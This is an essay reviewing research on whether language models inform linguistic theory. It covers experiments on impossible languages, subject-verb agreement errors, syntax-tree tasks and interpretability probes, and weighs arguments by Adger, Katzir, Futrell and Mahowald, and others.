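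The count of 28 treats tiny and large differences alike. Ziv and his co-authors also report about 81 hours of computing time at an hour per run, which leaves only one run for each version of each language. Where the curves nearly coincide, chance could decide which was lower. Their set-up also differed from that of Kallini and colleagues. They split all the languages into units at the spaces between words, used different training settings and placed their marker three units after every verb. They admit that such choices could change the results, but argue that a sound method shouldn't be so sensitive to them. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to their own results.

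These comparisons can change from one experiment to the next. In a related paper, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller transformer on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Reversing part of the sentence made English, Italian and Russian slightly harder for the model to learn, as Kallini and colleagues had found for English, but exchanging the first and third words made all four languages easier. Ordinary English was harder in this experiment than Italian or Russian with the displaced marker, whereas in the experiment with nine languages, Italian and Russian were harder than everything else, altered or not. Learning difficulty in these experiments evidently depends on much besides whether people could acquire the language.

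The outcome can also depend on the measure. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 in three sizes on twenty years of neuroscience papers, either as written or with every letter in reverse order. They tested each network on 200 pairs of abstracts, one real and one with a changed result, and took the one with the lower perplexity as its answer. The networks trained on reversed text did as well as the others, and the largest scored higher than human neuroscientists. But perplexity was higher on reversed text at every network size.

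Bolhuis and his colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that LLMs do not distinguish English from its reverse. It shows that a network can extract facts about neuroscience from reversed text, but both abstracts in a pair are grammatical, so the task hardly tests grammar. The networks did distinguish English from its reverse by the measure that Kallini and colleagues used. Luo and colleagues suggest that people shaped language for listeners who hear it in one direction, which would make it harder to predict backwards.

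Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that the type of network and the training text matter as well. They compared ordinary English with reversed English and with a language that puts "not" at the end of sentences with an odd number of words and at the beginning of sentences with an even number. The table shows GPT-2's average penalty at the end of training.

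| Training text | Ordinary English | Reversed | "Not" placed by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.81 | 1.63 |
| BabyLM texts | 2.81 | 3.54 | 2.73 |

On the BabyLM texts, reversal roughly doubled the perplexity, from about 17 to 34, but the counting rule made no real difference. Perplexity was slightly lower with the counting rule, perhaps because each sentence had an extra "not", a fairly predictable word that lowers the average. Long short-term memory networks learned all three languages about equally well. Wang and Ma trained each network only once, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable, but the difference between the types of network fits the older result of Mitchell and Bowers. It also means that the claim about impossible languages applies better to the networks Adger discussed in his talk than to the transformers in today's LLMs.

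### What is left of the claim

Futrell and Mahowald reject the idea that a model must fail at impossible languages to be informative about human ones. They say that language models share some human biases but not others, and that people may not pass this test themselves, given the results for impossible Italian. They would rather use models' successes and failures to find out which biases help a learner with language. These biases could be mild preferences that are useful for many tasks, whereas generative linguists have usually assumed strict limits specific to grammar.

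This is a good answer to the claim that LLMs are irrelevant to linguistics, but anyone who gives it accepts much of what Bowers and Mitchell say about the models themselves. The claim that language models learn impossible languages just as easily as natural ones is false as a general statement, because transformers learn scrambled English less well even when the scrambling follows a fixed rule. The results for reversal conflict. GPT-2 does learn counting rules, which are the ones generative linguists care about most, and its small disadvantage on them may be due to distance. All these experiments used networks no more advanced than GPT-2, and Ziv and his co-authors accept that the largest LLMs might behave differently.

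The weaker claim, that transformers can learn some languages unlike any that people speak, is well supported. To argue from this for a human language faculty, generative linguists need to show that children could not acquire those languages. Adger's experiments give evidence that adults expect words to follow the structure of meaning, but they don't show what children are unable to acquire. The natural next step would be to train networks on the same phrases and see whether they also predict "shoes blue two".

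## Can human-like output show that a machine has a human-like grammar?

Adger's claim that people and machines differ "deep down" relies on one kind of sentence. As he points out in his Serious Science talk, English speakers say "the foxes in my greenhouse are jumping around", although the noun next to the verb, "greenhouse", is singular. The verb agrees with "foxes", the main noun of its subject. To find that noun, a speaker has to group the words into a phrase with a smaller phrase inside it:

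[the foxes [in my greenhouse]] are jumping around

A learner who attended only to word order might make the verb agree with the nearest noun. That rule works for most English sentences but fails here. Counting back a fixed number of words also fails, because any number of words can come between the noun and the verb. Agreement is therefore a convenient test of hierarchical structure, and researchers have used it on neural networks for ten years.

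### The experiments behind Adger's claim

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested how well a small long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of network Adger discusses, could predict whether a verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural from the words before it. After training on about 121,500 sentences, the network was wrong only 0.83% of the time. But most of the test was easy, since the subject is often right next to its verb, and a version given only the nouns still got about 95% right.

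The harder sentences contain attractors, such as "greenhouse", which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. The full network's error rate was around 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and 17.6% when there were four attractors. The version that saw only nouns was wrong up to 84% of the time with four attractors, so the full network had learned something about structure.

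Linzen and colleagues had trained this network on the right answers. Networks that learned only to predict the next word, as LLMs do, performed much worse. Even a large Google model, among the best of its day, chose the wrong verb form 28.5% of the time with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement.

Adger doesn't name the comparison with people that he has in mind, but his description fits Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They recruited 384 people to choose between "is" and "are" after openings such as these:

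- The demo tape from the popular rock singers…
- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers…

Linzen and Leonard tested LSTMs on the same openings. Attractors caused errors in both people and networks, especially when the subject was singular and the attractor plural. But people made slightly fewer errors after the relative clause ("that promoted the rock singers") than after the phrase with "from", while the networks made many more, with error rates of up to 30%. In another experiment, adding a second attractor increased the networks' errors but not people's. Linzen and Leonard traced the networks' errors to a rule of thumb that relative clauses are short, which made the networks treat the clause as finished too early or too late.

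The result supports Adger, but less than he suggests. Linzen and Leonard concluded that the networks' representations differ from people's "at least in some respects". On sentences built like the one about the foxes, with a phrase such as "in my greenhouse", the networks made fewer errors than people did. The generative view also separates competence from performance, and it treats a slip like "the tape from the singers are" as a matter of performance, because the speaker usually knows better. A difference in slips could then mean that people and networks process sentences differently, without showing that they have different grammars.

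### What newer models get right

The errors soon became rarer. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review by Linzen and Marco Baroni, describes LSTMs from 2018 that were trained only to predict words but handled agreement well in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They still did badly on nested sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims". According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, the small transformer BERT was nearly perfect on the task from 2016, and additional attractors made no noticeable difference. Futrell and Mahowald report that on similar sentences, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after every plural subject and after 79% of singular ones. People get about 85% of such sentences right.

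Models from 2025 and 2026 are far stronger than any of these. GPT-5.4 scores over 90% on the constructions that linguists had used to support the poverty argument, and Futrell and Mahowald consider it obvious that the leading models have mastered normal usage. Adger's comparison of errors therefore no longer supports a claim about machines in general. If a current model differs from people on grammatical agreement, it is probably because people make more mistakes.

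Roni Katzir, one of the linguists behind the work on parasitic gaps, argued from other errors. In April 2023 Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, asked GPT-4 which of two sentences was better. Both said that a certain person had arrived. Both described that person as someone "that Mary met yesterday", and then added one of two further descriptions:

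- "that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow"
- "that John will talk to Ed about his new idea tomorrow"

The sentence with the second description is ungrammatical, because "his new idea" fills a gap that has to stay empty. GPT-4 chose that sentence as clearer and more informative. Katzir also asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", although the subject, "duck", is singular. He concluded that LLMs do not distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical.

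In another of Katzir's examples, GPT-3.5 couldn't work out who did what in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", and did no better when he told it to think longer. People struggle with such sentences too, but often succeed with more time, so generative linguists attribute their errors to performance rather than competence, meaning knowledge of the language. In Katzir's view, an LLM gains nothing from extra time, so its errors reflect a lack of competence. This would answer the objection to Adger's use of agreement errors, since people often correct their slips on rereading.

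Katzir offered these exchanges only as illustrations, and GPT-4 could already handle sentences like the one about the mouse. The claim that extra time doesn't help LLMs has since become doubtful. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes compared an early version of o1 with three older models. In each task, they asked the models for syntax trees of 30 newly written sentences. These trees are diagrams that show how words group into phrases. Three linguistics graduate students marked the answers.

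| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both structures of an ambiguous sentence, such as "Eliza wanted her cast out" | 33% or lower | 63% |
| Draw a sentence with phrases nested inside phrases of the same type | About 36% | 87% |
| Show where a moved word came from, as in "When do you think she will arrive?" | 20–27% | 93% |

The model could also extend nested sentences. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", it added another layer by replacing "the prose Nietzsche wrote" with "the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote". The new sentence is hard to read but grammatical. It means that Nietzsche admired a philosopher, who wrote the prose, which expressed the unprecedented worldview. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better because of its intermediate steps. If so, a model, like a person,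 can be able to work out more than its quick answers show.

But drawing trees is a poor test of grammar. Most fluent speakers can't do it, and LLMs have been trained on linguistics textbooks. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model may answer questions about grammar with an entirely different system from the one it uses to write. They object similarly to critics who asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald are professional linguists, and they weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics wanted and pointed out that it depends on which noun counts as the subject of "glart".

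In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) thinks ordinary use is what matters. If a model can pass for a human in conversation without conforming to minimalist syntax, the current version of Chomsky's theory, then "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". But minimalist syntax is meant to describe how people use language, and a machine might do it in a different way.

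### Why the same output can have different causes

Two programs can produce the same output in different ways. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8…), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and keeps adding the last two numbers. Another works backwards from the number it needs, finding the two before it and then finding each of those in the same way. The programs always give the same answers, but to find the thirtieth number, 832,040, the forward program needs 28 additions and the backward one needs 832,039.

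The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explaining such a system. The computational level is what the system computes and why, and it is the same for both programs here. The algorithmic level is the steps and representations the system uses, and these differ between the two programs. The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as a chip or a brain. Generative linguists usually place their theories at the computational level, as descriptions of what speakers know. But they mean the knowledge in a human mind, so a machine that produces the same sentences need not have the same grammar.

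In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) concludes that LLMs are inadequate models of human language at all three levels. He discusses implementation least, because the engineers who developed neural networks deliberately stopped following biology.

At the algorithmic level, Resnik responds to Futrell and Mahowald's argument that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so a brain and a network that both solve it will probably have something in common. Their best example is vision, where networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors that resemble those in the visual cortex. Resnik replies that language is several different problems, and that even similar problems can have different solutions. For example, sharks find prey by sensing electricity, while dolphins listen for echoes. He also imagines two aliens who become brilliant conversationalists by reading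 nearly everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours.

At the computational level, Resnik doubts that one elegant principle can explain so many aspects of language, because evolution adds new functions to old parts. He makes the same complaint about Chomsky's theories, so Adger can't simply adopt his argument. Resnik still values LLMs as tools. For example, researchers can use a model's word probabilities to test theories of why some sentences are harder to read.

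Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists should want to study the aliens. Dolphin scientists who came across sharks would learn a lot about what catching prey requires, even if the sharks did it differently. This is a good reason to study LLMs, but in giving it they concede that similar mechanisms must be shown rather than assumed from fluent output.

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt make a related point with astronomy. Earth-centred models predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately but got their arrangement wrong. Ladyman and Nefdt still accept LLMs as scientific models of some aspects of language, because a model can be useful without representing a mechanism.

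Generative linguists can't dismiss behaviour altogether, though, because they infer what people know mostly from judgements about sentences, which are also behaviour. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the same kind of inference should be allowed for networks. Better measurements help with both people and networks. Timing the two Fibonacci programs would distinguish them even though their answers don't, and psychologists measure reading times and errors for the same reason. Researchers can also examine a network's internal workings.

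### Changing a network's grammar from the inside

A transformer represents each word in a text as a list of numbers, or vector, which it revises from layer to layer. *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) describes an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues on how these vectors encode grammatical number. The researchers found a vector that corresponds to "plural" on English subject nouns. When they added it to the network's internal state, the network changed the form of the verb. In Adger's example, this would be like making the network continue "the fox in my greenhouse" with "are" without changing the text. The same vector also changed verb forms in other languages.

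This is better evidence than a correct answer, because it shows that the network uses an abstract feature for number. It doesn't show how the network finds the subject. Linzen and colleagues had already found a unit in their LSTM that tracked the subject's number and switched to the new subject when a relative clause began, but it failed in long clauses. For grouping, Futrell cites work in which the geometry of the vectors shows which words depend on which. The structures are hierarchical but sometimes wrong, and he and Mahowald warn that a flexible enough method of analysis can find structure that isn't there.

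Ahuja and colleagues tested grouping more directly, in an experiment that Futrell and Mahowald also describe. They trained networks on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb, so agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun always gave the same result. Given a subject like "the key to the cabinets", the networks preferred "is", so they had learned the hierarchical rule even though nothing in the text required it.

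These results count against Adger's 2019 statement that deep-learning systems treat words as sequences, not hierarchies. His statement was about what happens inside the machine, so he can't dismiss the evidence as mere output. The results don't show that LLMs and people have the same grammar. Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that they do, and they think linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know. They call LLMs a proof of concept for usage-based theories, which hold that grammar emerges from patterns of use and that its categories have fuzzy edges. In one study they cite, a network represented the subjects of passive sentences as less typical subjects than those of active ones.

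McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, objects that networks can embody generative theories just as well. He and his colleagues produced many artificial languages from a generative theory of what kinds of syllables a language can have. They trained a network on these languages one after another until it had learned what such languages tend to be like. It could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while an ordinary network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with far more data. McCoy suggests that a strict limit in the theory had become a strong preference in the network.

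McCoy's experiment shows that neural networks are compatible with either side's view. It reveals less about what ordinary LLMs have learned, because McCoy and his colleagues built linguistic theory into their network. Katzir had already said that building linguists' ideas into an LLM means using linguistic theory to design the model, not using the model as a theory. McCoy thinks ordinary models may have picked up similar biases on their own, perhaps from computer code. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible, and say it would be "a striking victory for generativism" if a learner with few initial biases arrived at the structures that generative linguists propose.

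### What could count against a theory of grammar

Ramchand thinks LLMs already support Chomsky in one respect. Engineers trained them only to predict words, and they did it better by learning hidden syntactic structure. Word statistics alone were not enough, as Chomsky had said. She also argues that LLMs are not theories of language, because a theory has to state the laws behind its predictions. A large enough neural network can approximate any computable function, so one could learn to predict the force of gravity at any distance without anybody being able to read the law of gravity from its weights.

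If a network's internal structure is too opaque to teach us anything about language, then it can't confirm Chomsky's views either. The argument from approximation is also weaker than Ramchand needs. It shows that for any pattern, some setting of the weights would fit it, but not which pattern training will find. Ahuja's networks didn't learn to agree with the nearest noun, which is informative because they could have learned either rule.

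Her point about theories is stronger. A generative grammar is a claim about human minds, and a machine that writes good English by other means doesn't contradict it. But generative linguists have also made claims about what machines could learn. Futrell and Mahowald recall that in 2011 Robert Berwick, Chomsky and two colleagues doubted that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, could do much better than programs that count pairs of neighbouring words. Model results have refuted that forecast. They can also refute the claim that no learner could get hierarchical structure from text without having it built in.

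Katzir says that a model of human language must at least reach human judgements from a human amount of data. He treats failure as evidence against LLMs, but thinks success would prove little because a very different system might also pass. This is logically sound, but it means that if LLMs pass every test he sets, he loses an argument against rival theories while his own theory is not weakened.

Katzir's theory is open to other evidence. He lists patterns that hold in every language linguists have checked. For example, no known language has a word like "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers, although English easily expresses that idea with "outnumber". Words like "every" and "most" concern only the boys and what is true of them. A language with "gleeb" would count against the proposed universal, as would a simpler explanation of the pattern that required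 no innate grammar, though Katzir says nobody has one.

Ramchand says generative linguists have put a lot of effort into arguing that they needn't explain performance. She says it is "no longer defensible to stick cosily to our computational level". A grammar with no account of how people use it makes no predictions about reading times, errors or brain activity, so those measurements can't refute it.

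The demo tapes example gives an idea of what she is asking for. Before anyone tested a network on these sentences, psychologists had explained why a relative clause should mislead people less than a phrase with "from", because the extra structure around the clause keeps the nouns inside it from interfering with the subject. This explanation predicts errors from a claim about hierarchy, and the prediction could have failed. Linzen and Leonard's participants did show the predicted difference, but it was small, and only one of the three versions of the experiment showed it clearly on its own.
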